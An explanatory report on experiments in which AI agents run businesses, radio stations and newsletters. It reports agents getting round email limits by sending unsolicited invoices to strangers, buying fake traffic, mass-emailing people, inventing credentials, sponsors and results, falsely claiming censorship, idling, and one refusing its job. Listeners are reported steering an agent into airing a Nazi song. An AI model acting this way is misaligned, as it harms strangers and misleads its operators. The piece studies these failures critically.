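Finding customers is hard for people too. Werdelin (2026), in *AI Can Build Your Product in a Day*, describes an eight-week start-up camp that his company ran for more than 500 people, most of them first-time founders. With AI tools, most had a working product within a couple of weeks, but only about one in ten made a sale. Almost none of the first buyers were strangers. They agreed to buy by text message, on a call or in person, and Werdelin found no founder whose first sale came from a stranger on a checkout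 page alone. Advertising brought one founder more than 40 sign-ups but no buyers, though it worked for a golf app, which Werdelin thinks is because golfers already know what they want to fix.

An agent has no friends or former colleagues to sell to, and many online communities try to keep bots out, but it can usually still send email. If an agent emails 1,000 strangers about a $49 report and one of them buys it, the agent is $49 ahead, because the messages cost almost nothing to send. The other 999 each lose a little time, but that doesn't reduce the revenue the agent is trying to raise. A deadline makes email even more attractive, because a good reputation or search ranking takes months to build.

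Agents do much better when someone else has already brought buyers and sellers together. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article from September 2026, describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic's Claude traded second-hand goods on behalf of 69 employees. It closed 186 deals, for goods worth about $4,000, without human intervention. Claude had to agree on prices, but everyone involved had already joined the market.

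### Twenty-four hours with an existing app

Saul, the agent that Bottleneck Labs ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, started with an existing business, a simple iPhone app called GutCheck that had 61 users. Its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now", which did not specify how growth would be measured or limit how Saul could achieve it.

Saul began sensibly by reviewing the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It found several ways to improve the software and made some of the changes. It then decided its time was better spent finding users, but had trouble reaching any. It couldn't post on the discussion site Reddit or on Product Hunt, where people present new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta.

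One approach resembled the way Werdelin's founders found buyers. Saul wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, asking to mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed within a few hours. When the forum's check for automated visitors blocked Saul, Roberts posted the message himself at Saul's request. This took up a volunteer's time, but Saul had asked first and the app was relevant to the group's members.

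Saul also sent the stream of emails to the app's testers and paid $99.50 for 50 new testers. Bottleneck Labs reports that the campaign was meant to get these testers to pay for the app, so Saul was paying people to become customers. After 24 hours the app had five new users, for a total of 66, and no new revenue. Even if all five came from the campaign, they cost about $20 each.

Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline, but Saul's money fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. The other $347.50 is probably what it cost to run the model, which processed 320.7 million input tokens. In its next test, Bottleneck Labs counted both model fees and the agents' spending as losses. That explanation would put the price at about $1.08 per million input tokens, though, while the same calculation for the next test gives about $10. The models in that test may have been more expensive,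 or repeated text may be counted differently in the two totals.

### Seven models with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (5 September 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment. Seven models each got 72 hours, $300, an unlocked Mac mini, an email address and a Stripe account. This time they had to invent a business. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

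The agents earned nothing except $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid to itself. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 visitors whom Bottleneck Labs considered authentic. They spent $359.80 of their combined $2,100 in starting capital, and etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade report on the test, gives the model fees as $2,833.35. Spending and fees together came to about $456 per agent, so each would have needed to earn more than its starting capital in three days to break even.

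Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up CodeProbe, a service that checks publicly available software for problems. It wrote free reports on several projects and emailed them to the owners. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription from a second provider and sent another 113 messages before that company blocked it as well. Qwen then noticed that Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers and that Qwen's sending limits did not apply to those emails. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing.

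Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs under the name ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News, including 373 from one thread for job seekers, and emailed people to offer a free check followed by a paid rewrite. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Grok also found that it could get around its email limit by sending invoices through Stripe, and billed strangers $81. These invoices and Qwen's add up to the $12,431 in the headline.

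Meta's Muse 1.2 also started a CV service. According to etailment, after spam filters stopped it, it ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free trial of a service that sells automated traffic. These could have made the site look busier without bringing in any buyers.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Saul, did the least damage of these four. It offered to repair a web page within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies. According to etailment, it then spent $58 on advertising services, which brought 48 unique visitors and one attempt to place a $19 order without paying. That figure is hard to reconcile with Bottleneck Labs' total of 11 authentic visitors for all seven agents. Either most of the 48 visitors were automated, or the two sources counted different things.

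The other three models also earned nothing, and sent no invoices.

### Why an invoice is worse than an advertisement

A busy person can delete an advertisement but might pay an uninvited invoice, assuming that a colleague ordered the work. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether sending such an invoice was too aggressive, then decided that billing the recipients for the next level was "a legitimate sales action" because they had already received a free report.

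Bottleneck Labs considers this misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their goal by means their operator would not accept. The company had asked for as much money as possible, but few people would read that as a request for false bills. Qwen also raised the right question unprompted, then found reasons to go ahead anyway. A rule against billing people who had not ordered anything would have removed the ambiguity, though a model capable of that reasoning might have found an exception to the rule too.

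The email limits failed because they applied only to email. Providers cap outgoing mail partly to stop spam, but both agents treated the cap as a delivery problem. An operator who wants to protect strangers from spam would have to limit contact with them through every account the agent holds, including accounts meant mainly for other purposes.

### How much one run per model can tell us

The lack of revenue is weaker evidence than it looks. If each agent had the same one-in-ten chance of a sale as the founders in Werdelin's camp, the chance that all seven would fail would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The founders also had eight weeks, while the agents had three days at most. Bottleneck Labs rightly stopped Qwen and Grok early after recipients complained and cancelled every invoice, so nobody knows how many people would have paid.

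The test can't rank the models either, because each ran only once, and in the simulated vending business the same model could prosper in one run and collapse in the next. On a second attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced invoices and Qwen might have produced none. Saul's behaviour in the first test also suggests that a model can act differently from one test to another, since the model that was comparatively restrained in August had earlier sent streams of emails and paid for users.

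The test shows that these things can happen with models anyone could buy in 2026. Two agents from different companies hit the same obstacle and independently chose the same way around it. This suggests the situation contributed as much as any quirk of one model.

Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of its time, by telling its harness to wake it later. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row according to Bottleneck Labs, and more than 50 according to etailment. Either figure is more than half of its three-day limit, and nobody at the company had asked it to sleep. Sleeping can be reasonable when an agent has sent messages and is waiting for replies, and it avoids model fees.

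### A business that rules out spam

Tally, the agent trying to turn $100 into $10,000, works under different instructions. Running Unattended lists its rules, which forbid spam, fake reviews, invented personas and pretending that a human is behind the business. Tally's 60 days end on 26 November 2026.

Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026) explains how Tally, an AI agent, switched products on day 11. Its first product was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Tally needed 257 buyers to reach its target and found none. It then scored 27 ideas on questions such as whether people in that market were already paying, and whether they would buy from a seller that admitted to being an AI. It chose shaders, small programs that create visual effects in games, for the Godot game engine. Within three days it had built two packs. It tested them in two versions of Godot and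 fixed four effects that caused errors.

The paid pack costs at least $6, so reaching the $10,000 target would now take up to 1,667 sales. By 12 October, day 15, the page selling it had 19 views, and two strangers had opened the checkout and left without paying. Tally had earned and spent nothing. It considered the target out of reach and forecast between $0 and $500 for the remaining 45 days.

Like Saul, Tally could do the technical work but had trouble reaching buyers. It tried to sign up to itch.io to list the pack, but the site blocked its browser. It needed its owner to create the account, and he had not answered its messages since day 2. The next morning, Tally put the pack on its own site and concluded that it should stop making plans that depend on him. The owner's silence is fair, since the experiment is about an agent working alone, but it also removes the easiest way to get past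 a sign-up check meant for people.

Tally also ended its work sessions early. They typically lasted about four minutes, although its instructions allowed for 60, and it usually explained that everything else depended on the owner. It has since required itself to write down a reason whenever it stops before 45 minutes. Almost all of Bottleneck Labs' agents idled in a similar way. A model that considers its task blocked ends its turn, whereas an employee might look for other work out of boredom or fear of the boss.

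Tally had 61 visitors in its second week without any mass emailing, while the seven agents together had 11. This doesn't show that honest promotion works better, because the visitors were counted differently and Tally had a whole week. But the comparison suggests that the 2,797 emails achieved little. Tally may have avoided spamming because of its rules, or because it had 60 days instead of three. All of Tally's figures are self-reported.

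### What agents tell people outside the project

Agents looking for customers or donors write to people who cannot easily check what they say. Since 2025, the AI Village, a project of the organisation Sage, has given several agents at a time a shared chat and open-ended goals, including raising money and running online shops. The public can watch them work. In November 2025 the project published a review of errors, hallucinations and lies in what the agents told humans. A May 2026 post on fundraising is titled "More capable AI, less money raised", and its subtitle adds that having human donors helps.

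*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up to build an app. Ratliff and an agent called Kyle were joint chief executives, and other agents were in charge of sales, technology and personnel. Ratliff estimates that 10% of what the agents told him was made up. The technology chief reported a 40% improvement in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed a degree from Stanford and a seven-figure investment in the company, either of which could mislead an investor.

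Once an agent had made something up, it also stored the claim in its memory and later treated it as fact, as happened with Vendo's false purchase records in *Fortune*'s trial. Ratliff could catch many of these inventions because he knew what the company had done, but a stranger reading an email from Kyle would not know that.

Tally also made false statements. Its terms promised delivery "right away", when customers would have to wait hours for an email, and it misread the rules of another company's marketplace. It publicly corrected both errors within days. Tally had no customers, so no one had relied on the delivery promise.

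HurumoAI had a few users but no revenue by May 2026. LinkedIn banned all of the company's agents for breaking its rules on automated accounts, though Kyle collected more than 300 connections first. After Ratliff joked about a company trip, the agents exchanged over 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 in model fees before he stopped them. The agent that supervised his human intern fired her by voicemail and then messaged her as though she still worked there. This happened months before Luna's case in San Francisco, so the claim that Luna's was the first known firing by an AI manager is doubtful.

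### Founders who direct agents

Agents are doing much more in companies where a person is in charge. A *Financial Times* report in the *Irish Times* describes a two-person London start-up where each person has five screens of agents working on complex tasks. Another founder has no employees and a drug in animal testing. A Helsinki company has put an agent in charge of building an automated biology laboratory, with a budget of about $500,000 for buying instruments and instructing contractors.

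Here, an agent counts as running a firm if it chooses what to sell and whom to approach, and keeps working when nobody gives it a new task. By that test, humans manage most of these companies, using unusually productive software. The two Londoners keep checking their agents' work and assigning new tasks, which they find exhausting. The laboratory agent comes closer to running a firm because it coordinates a whole project. But it didn't have to find a customer, and its founders had already built two such laboratories and recorded what they had learned before giving it the job of building a third.

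The founders also bring in potential customers, which the agents in the experiments lacked. At a start-up that makes software for reviewing architects' drawings, a person arranged a conversation with potential customers. The start-up recorded it, gave the recording to Anthropic's programming tool and returned two days later with a prototype the tool had built from the discussion.

Figures on new companies are weak evidence of agents running them. Americans filed fewer than 80,000 business applications a week on average in the 15 years to 2019, and the weekly number has almost always exceeded 100,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some or all of the rise may have come in the nearly three years between those periods, before ChatGPT. In Britain, the number of new companies in application software rose by 40% to 28,100 in the first half of 2026. This is a more direct sign that AI makes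 it easier to start such a firm, but the figure counts registered companies, which may never sell anything.

Easier outreach also makes each message less effective. Vincent Huguet, who co-founded a platform for freelance workers, told the newspaper that new companies will need good human salespeople because AI agents are flooding potential clients with spam. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, September 2026) describes iLands, a platform whose agents carry out useless tasks and then ask people for money. The more agents do this, the more likely people are to ignore an honest offer from an agent like Tally.

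### Buying a company that already has customers

Skyfall AI, a start-up backed by the investment company Fidelity, plans to avoid the search for first customers by buying businesses that already have them. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) summarises the plan, which Skyfall announced in July. Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and put its AI in charge of prices, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. The company aimed to double revenue within six months.

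By 9 November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and put its agent, Steve, to work on them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, which more than meets the target. Another still earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it. These are the best commercial results so far for an agent in this kind of role, but percentages don't show how large a business is. For example, monthly revenue that rises from $1,000 to $2,277 has grown by 127.7% but wouldn't pay one person's salary. Small companies can also grow quickly after a sale for other reasons, such as new money for advertising.

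It is less clear that Steve runs these companies alone. In its announcement, Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, but adds that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the decisions that are critical to the business. Humans therefore do considerably more than the paperwork the July plan assigned to them, and their role is close to that of the founders in London. Steve was also not the first AI to get the title, because NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, had earlier appointed an AI system called Tang Yu as its rotating chief executive.

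Andon Labs wants outside customers to delegate more to AI agents. In September it opened a platform called Pion to a waiting list. The customer sets a general direction, and a lead agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents, which have email, telephone, browser and bank access. The customer can step in at any point but doesn't have to. Andon Labs acknowledges the risks of autonomous companies that nobody controls and says automated monitoring is its top priority. It is also offering some teams grants to try the platform.

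Andon Labs doesn't promise its customers a profit. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the company admits the projects on Pion still lose money. The shop and the café do, but the vending machine at Anthropic is profitable.

The largest reported income in this field comes from selling automation to other people. Ben Broca's company Polsia offers a product that starts and runs businesses automatically, and Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* reports that it was taking in $500,000 a month after three months. The figure rests on the founder's account, and it measures how many people will pay to have an agent run a business, not what those businesses earn. An agent selling automation on its own may still earn nothing. On its second day, Tally came across another AI that had spent about 200 days selling kits for running agents, and whose website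 still showed no revenue.

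## Running radio stations

A radio station has to broadcast day and night, whereas an agent that runs a website can pause while it waits for replies, as most of Bottleneck Labs' agents did. In December 2025, Andon Labs gave four models an internet radio station each and called the group Andon FM. Claude got Thinking Frequencies, GPT got OpenAIR, Gemini got Backlink Broadcast, and Grok, xAI's model, got Grok and Roll Radio.

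Andon Labs gave each agent $20, enough to buy a few songs, and the same prompt. In the prompt, Andon Labs told them to "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit", so it had asked for some of the eccentricity that followed. It also told them, "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

In *We let AIs run radio stations*, a Hacker News discussion, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs (posting as lukaspetersson) said the company wanted to find out which model is best at running a station and was not trying to make good radio. He compared the project to Vending-Bench, which he described as one measure of whether AIs can acquire resources by themselves, as they would need to do before taking over. In the Verge article *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone*, O'Brien called the stations a stunt and wrote that almost everything Andon Labs does "feels like a satirical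 art project".

### One cycle at a station

All four agents worked in the same basic harness. The order of the work varied, but a cycle included most of these steps.

1. The harness wakes the agent and gives it the state of the station, such as the time, the song that has just ended and what is left in the queue.
2. If the queue is short, the agent searches for a song, pays for it and adds it to its music library.
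3. The agent writes some commentary, and speech software reads it out. One morning in its first week, Gemini told listeners that George Harrison wrote "Here Comes the Sun" in Eric Clapton's garden while avoiding a meeting, gave the time as 9:42, and played the song.
4. It searches the web for news or another subject, and plans later shows in its schedule.
5. It answers callers and replies to posts on X.
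6. It checks its finances and listener numbers, and may look for a sponsor.
7. The harness adds the commentary and the results of the tool calls to the history, which the model reads in the next cycle.

For the first five months, the agents had little to do in step 5. Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with help from ChatGPT that summarises Andon Labs' later reports, says the agents had almost no listeners. Apart from web search results, much of what each model read was therefore its own earlier output.

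### "Stay in the manifest"

Andon Labs thought Gemini was arguably the best presenter of the four in its first week. But within 96 hours of the launch, it was running out of material and began describing historical disasters, following each with a pop song. After a report on the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. Gemini chose the song deliberately, writing in its reasoning that "the theme is trees falling." There it treated the match as a neat transition and did not consider how it might sound to a listener.

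On 17 December Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, and the commentary filled with phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "visceral anchors". On 6 January the agent first signed off with "Stay in the manifest." It used the phrase 80 times on 10 January and 229 times on 14 January, when it averaged about once every six minutes. By February it was rotating through eight show names tied to the time of day, including "The System Pulse" at 4 a.m., and used the same paragraph structure and sign-off each time. Andon Labs found this template in about 99% of the commentary.

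A feedback loop probably explains most of this. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, given the text it has just read. If several recent pieces of commentary end with "Stay in the manifest", the model is likely to end the next one the same way. That piece is then added to the history, which makes the phrase even more likely to appear again.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model reads its last 50 pieces of commentary, and its chance of using a phrase in the next piece is 1.5 times the share of those pieces that contain it. A phrase that appears in 2 of the 50 has a 6% chance of appearing in the next piece. It will appear in about 3 of the next 50 pieces, 4 or 5 of the 50 after that, and nearly all of them after about eight rounds. If the chance were half the phrase's share, the phrase would soon disappear, which is why most of what a presenter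 says never becomes a catchphrase.

The real counts roughly fit this pattern. If Gemini used the phrase once on 6 January, its use tripled every day until 10 January. Over the next four days it grew by only about 30% a day, as we'd expect once a large share of the commentary already contained it. But counts for three dates can't establish the cause, and the model clearly contributed. The jargon began when Flash went on air, but the catchphrase didn't appear until almost three weeks later. The jargon may have come from the model, and the history may have led it to keep repeating one phrase.

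The loop can make an agent repeat outdated facts as well as phrases. Grok announced "weather is fifty six degrees with clear skies" about every three minutes for 84 days, roughly 40,000 times. The temperature may have been correct at first, but Grok then seems to have based each announcement on the previous one, much as Vendo relied on its false records of purchases.

A harness could weaken the loop by giving the model a list of recent songs and subjects instead of the full text of its old commentary. The agent would have more trouble referring to earlier jokes, so the station would lose some continuity.

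### What Grok read aloud

O'Brien quotes a Grok broadcast that includes the words "Jab juggernaut! Song: Dylan Lonesome. Yes. Text." These sound like Grok's own planning notes being read out, which is a simpler explanation than O'Brien's, that Grok seemed to forget how the English language worked. In another broadcast, Grok told listeners that it had added notes to "the u f o comedy hour block" and read out the block's ID number. It had apparently written its records in the place meant for spoken commentary.

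By the time the public arrived in May, the station was running on Grok 4.3 and had got stuck again. One listener heard it repeatedly introduce "All Blues" by Miles Davis with the same sentence, in a slightly different voice each time, and another found it still doing so five hours later. The station's statistics page showed it had played Darude's "Sandstorm" 228 times in 14 days. A reader guessed that the history had outgrown the context window, so the system prompt had dropped out of the input. Petersson blamed the model, saying that Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well". The other three stations used the same harness without getting stuck in this way, which supports his explanation, though a harness can suit one model better than another.

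Outside input seems able to interrupt a loop. Another listener later heard the agent thank a donor who had asked for more variety, and the agent chose a tune by Bill Evans, who played piano on "All Blues".

### The steady station and the one that tried to stop

GPT's station was the steadiest of the four and the safest for an owner who wanted one that needed little attention. It mostly avoided politics, and its strangest broadcasts resembled poetry, such as a postcard "to the office stairwell window that only gives you one rectangle of sky".

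Claude tried to quit. It argued that making it work 24 hours a day was inhumane, talked about unions and strikes, and questioned whether its broadcast was real. But the station was still on air in July. An agent can't end its job by saying it has finished, because the harness will wake it again.

People have written a lot about exhausting, pointless shifts, and the prompt had told Claude that its shift would never end. A model could continue that theme without experiencing anything like tiredness. One Hacker News reader compared the agents to people in solitary confinement who have to present radio all day with only a news feed for company. The comparison is useful as a description of the input, because nobody was replying to Claude, so once it started writing about its working conditions, little prompted it to change the subject.

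Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused to continue in the original Vending-Bench, because it believed its business had already closed, whereas Claude at the radio station objected to the job itself. Such an objection may leave the owner with a silent station, but it is the opposite of resisting shutdown.

### How Claude's station became political

In January 2026 an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Claude found the story, and Thinking Frequencies began to criticise the government often. It played Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and Pete Seeger's "Solidarity Forever". After describing tear gas in Minneapolis, it introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent. On 23 January it addressed ICE agents directly.

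O'Brien writes that Claude first tried to quit and then became an activist. The two themes may have reinforced each other, since songs about solidarity suit both strikes and protests.

Claude's choice of this story may have been arbitrary. If its searches that week had turned up a different event, it might have taken up a different cause. The feedback loop would explain why it stayed with the subject. After several broadcasts about the protests, another search about them becomes more likely, and each search returns new developments. Claude therefore had enough fresh material to stay on one subject for weeks, while Gemini had only its own phrases to repeat.

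The political direction may not have been arbitrary, even if the choice of story was. To test that, Andon Labs would have to give the same model comparable stories that appeal to different political sides and see which ones it takes up. GPT's programme was mostly apolitical in the same months, which suggests that the model affects whether a news event turns into a campaign.

This is a clear case of drift, because nobody at Andon Labs had decided that the station should take a political position. It is also harder to detect automatically than a catchphrase, because ordinary software can count how often a presenter says "Stay in the manifest", but someone has to decide how much coverage of a killing is too much.

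### A $45 sponsor and some imaginary ones

Gemini got the stations' only sponsorship deal before the public launch, in which a start-up paid $45 for a month of advertisements. Grok also claimed to have sponsors, but it had made them up.

When Gemini could no longer pay for new music, it told listeners that it was experiencing "an absolute digital blockade" by corporate algorithms and claimed censorship. In fact, the market had rejected its two payments. The simulated vending agent made the same kind of mistake when it reported its $2 daily fee to the FBI.

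Andon Labs later changed the harness. According to Shimabukuro, the agents could by then write software, buy advertisements and email people, but they mostly kept buying songs, talking and reacting to messages. They tended to spend any income quickly on more songs instead of trying to attract listeners. So a lack of tools can't be the main reason for their weak business results. Buying a song gives an agent something to play immediately, while finding a sponsor takes several emails and may fail.

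### When listeners arrived

The stations opened to the public on 14 May 2026, and press coverage brought thousands of listeners. Shimabukuro reports the figures from a follow-up that Andon Labs published on 7 July. The last column is revenue divided by hours.

| Agent | Hours of listening | Revenue | Revenue per hour of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
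| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

The listening hours amount to a small audience, an average of 21 to 27 people at any one time across all four stations in the weeks since the launch. Claude's station had about nine to eleven of them, and they stayed for 18.5 minutes on average.

The total revenue of about $5,700 is far more than the $45 Gemini had raised before, but much of the increase was due to publicity. The agents had done little to attract these listeners, who came because Andon Labs had written about the stations and journalists had picked up the story. Claude's political broadcasts and its attempt to quit were among the most striking parts of that story. Any model fees and speech costs would also have to be deducted from the $5,700.

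Claude led Gemini by only about 15% in hours of listening, though Shimabukuro describes it as the leader by a wide margin. Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style. GPT engaged with listeners less, which may help explain why its station finished third despite being the steadiest. GPT's station also earned less per hour of listening than Grok's, even though Grok's had spent part of the period repeating itself.

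Some listeners tried to manipulate the agents. After someone paid Grok one dollar, it treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Others persuaded Gemini to change languages and, once, to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. The model that reads callers' requests also controls the queue, whereas at a conventional station a caller has to persuade a person to play a song.

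Before the stations had listeners, the agents had mostly their own words to respond to. A few weeks of public broadcasting fixed that, but the agents were then too ready to do what strangers suggested. Grok's station eventually got so bad that Andon Labs paused it.

### Do the models have personalities?

The stations differed greatly, but the experiment can't show that the models caused the differences. It therefore doesn't support describing Claude as the activist and GPT as the poet, as many readers did.

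Each model ran only one station. If results varied as much between stations as between runs of Vending-Bench, a second Claude station might have spent January on a different subject. A Hacker News reader asked lukaspetersson how two separate Claudes would behave and whether they would develop similar personalities. The most direct way to find out would be to run two Claude stations.

Andon Labs also replaced the models during the run. Gemini's station ran on 3 Pro for a week, on 3 Flash until 28 April, and on 3.1 Pro from 30 April. Claude's station was using Opus 4.7 by May, but an earlier model must have addressed ICE agents in January, because even Opus 4.6 came out only in February. "Claude" and "Gemini" therefore each refer to a series of models that shared a history.

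That history makes it hard to tell why a style survives a change of model. The new version may sound like the old one because of the company's training, or because it is copying the broadcasts it reads. Andon Labs could distinguish between these explanations by starting a station with an empty history, or by giving GPT the history of Claude's station to see whether it continues the protest.

The company also added tools at different dates, so a station that started covering the news after its agent gained a way to find it may not have changed character. Gemini's decline began before any model replacement. Gemini 3 Pro told the pleasant story about George Harrison and, a few days later, paired a cyclone with "Timber".

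Some differences probably do come from the models. All of them had the same harness, but only Grok repeated one weather report for almost three months and later got stuck on a single sentence. GPT also stayed restrained for months when it could have taken up almost any subject. An owner could reasonably choose GPT over Grok as a presenter on this evidence, but couldn't use it to predict what GPT would do at a second station or after a year.

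### AI presenters with human editors

Other stations have used AI presenters without giving an agent control of the business. In an early trial in April 2023, a Swiss public station had an AI write news for the year 2070, including the opening of an underwater restaurant in Lake Zurich. Fortune (2023) reports that Antoine Multone, the station's head, was ready to cancel the project if his staff did not fully support it. Hundreds of listeners sent messages, including one that complained about boring jokes.

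In mid-2024 a station called Phoebe…Curiously Alternative became what its founder describes as the first fully AI-generated radio platform to run around the clock. In the same account, carried by RadioInsight, the founder credits a long list of experienced radio people with making it possible, so "AI-generated" describes how the station produced its programmes and does not mean that an AI was in charge.

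Radio Tel Aviv has published an account of how its presenter, Odelia AI, works. Gemini drafts the script, a person reviews and edits it, and software from ElevenLabs generates the voice. By June 2026 Odelia had presented a two-hour weekday programme for six months without missing a show, according to the project.

Both Radio Tel Aviv and Andon Labs used versions of Gemini, but Odelia's job is much less risky. Odelia is on air for about 10 hours a week, so it needs far less material than a station that broadcasts around the clock. An editor would probably notice a catchphrase by its third appearance, and could remove "Timber" from a script about a cyclone before it aired. A listener who wants a Nazi song would have to get the request past the editor. But a person has to spend time on every script, which would hardly be practical for 24 hours of commentary a day.

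Listeners can't tell from the voice whether anyone has checked the script. Since 1 July 2026, Australian commercial stations have had to disclose when they use a synthetic voice to present a regular programme or the news. They would have to make the same disclosure for a presenter like Odelia as for one like Grok.

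## Writing and publishing newsletters

A newsletter comes out once a day or once a week, so an editor has time to read every word before the audience does, unlike at a round-the-clock radio station. Some operators have a person approve what an agent writes, while others let the agent write and send whole editions.

### From a news item to an inbox

RuntimeWire is a technology news site that its founder, Ryan Merket, runs alone, using AI agents. It also emails a recap to subscribers. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes the software, and *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* (Ingram) reports operating figures from the founder. Production at such an outlet has seven steps.

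1. Find items. Every 30 seconds, RuntimeWire's software looks for news feeds, web pages and social media lists that are due for a check. This rarely needs a person.
2. Select. A small, fast model sorts up to 25 candidates at a time and drops those older than about 48 hours. In its first 11 weeks the site published 1,627 articles, or 2.3% of 71,796 candidate stories. The operator writes the selection rules but seldom makes the choices.
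3. Draft. A model writes the text, usually with a style guide in its input.
4. Check facts. Software or another agent compares the draft with its sources.
5. Edit. This is where a person most often comes back in, at least to read the draft.
6. Send. Either a person approves the edition or the harness sends it on schedule.
7. Answer readers. A person does this, or nobody does. KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025), a radio station's report, mentions an automated newsletter in Pueblo that never answered a reporter's emailed questions.

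RuntimeWire's best-known article needed a person at the first step. In August 2026 the site reported on an OpenAI talk at a security conference more than three hours before *Wired* did. Merket noticed posts about the talk and gave his agents a transcript, and the article was online about six minutes later. His role at the fifth step is less clear. His email to Ingram said that a human editor makes the final call, but Ingram writes that many articles go out automatically or with minimal oversight. Merket also published more than 80 articles during a week of camping with only his phone, which must have left little time for close editing.

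### Why sending is the critical permission

Once a newsletter arrives, the subscriber's copy is on a server that the sender doesn't control. The sender can email a correction, but some people will open only the first message. If a website publishes a false headline at 7:00 and someone fixes it at 7:10, later visitors see the right version, whereas a newsletter sent at 7:00 has already delivered the false headline to its subscribers.

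*How We Built an Agent-Run News Site in 24 Hours* (2026) describes RunAgentRun, a news site for small businesses. One agent built and supervises the site, while a cheaper model researches and drafts articles three times a day. The site publishes on its own schedule, and its owner can reverse any change an agent makes. The operator promises that a human checks the weekly email, which can't be reversed once sent. If the operator's claims are accurate, a person reviews the work where mistakes are hardest to undo.

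Filthy Monkey is a newsletter by an agent called Skippy. Its owner, Paul, reviews the first few editions, and after that Skippy is supposed to write, schedule and send every edition without his review. The edition that announces this plan ends with a note that the human approved it. That may well be true, but if later editions carry the same note, subscribers won't know when Paul has stopped reviewing them.

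An operator who doesn't want to approve every edition could have the harness hold each one for an hour and alert a person, who could stop it before it goes out. "Undo" buttons in email programs work similarly, by delaying the message for a few seconds.

### What a check before sending can catch

RunAgentRun's software blocks claims that have no source, which should help prevent pure invention. In 2023, an automated audio summary at ARLnow, a local news site in Virginia, failed to pass the day's stories to the model, so the model made up convincing ones, according to Nieman Lab's *Can AI help local newsrooms streamline their newsletters?* (2023). An ordinary software check that stopped the program when the list of stories was empty could have prevented this.

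A claim that misreports a real source is harder to catch. Civic Sunlight, a start-up in Maine, uses language models to turn recordings of council meetings into newsletters, with links to the relevant moments in the video. CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) reports that Civic Sunlight's newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, announced that the council had approved funding for two projects. The council had only discussed the first, and the second had been funded years earlier. A check for missing links would not have caught these errors. A person or a program would have had to compare the newsletter with the recording.

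Civic Sunlight's co-founder Tom Cochran says the model is typically 90 to 95% accurate. If that is the share of its statements that are correct, and errors occur independently, an edition with ten statements has about a 35 to 60% chance of being error-free. After the early mistakes, the founders partnered with a local newspaper, the *Midcoast Villager*, whose reporters use the summaries as leads for their own reporting.

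### Hundreds of towns and one editor

Good Daily is a network of local newsletters that Matthew Henderson ran alone from New York. Its automated agents choose local news stories, summarise them, approve the text and publish it in 355 towns and cities, according to an investigation by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, quoted by KUNC. Deck (2025) later logged 337 editions in 47 states, so the founder's figure of 355 is about right. The newsletters did not disclose that a language model had written the summaries. They all carried the same seven testimonials, supposedly from residents of each town.

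In *I Stopped Writing Substack Notes. 8 AI Agents Do It Now*, Tomsic describes a system that drafts 35 Notes each week, which are short posts on the newsletter platform Substack. Five of its eight prompts are for research, one is for planning the week, one is for writing, and one is for reviewing how the posts performed. Tomsic reads and edits every draft, and the system can't publish without her approval. It then compares its drafts with what she published and turns her corrections into rules for the following week. She says that the system costs about $6 a month and that she now rewrites less than she did at first.

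Tomsic calls the system a workflow because it doesn't choose its own goals. She never uses it for her emailed newsletter because she enjoys writing that herself, not because she thinks email is risky.

Volume largely explains the two operators' choices. Tomsic needs 70 minutes a week if she spends two minutes on each note, but Henderson would have needed 59 hours a day to spend ten minutes on each of 355 daily editions.

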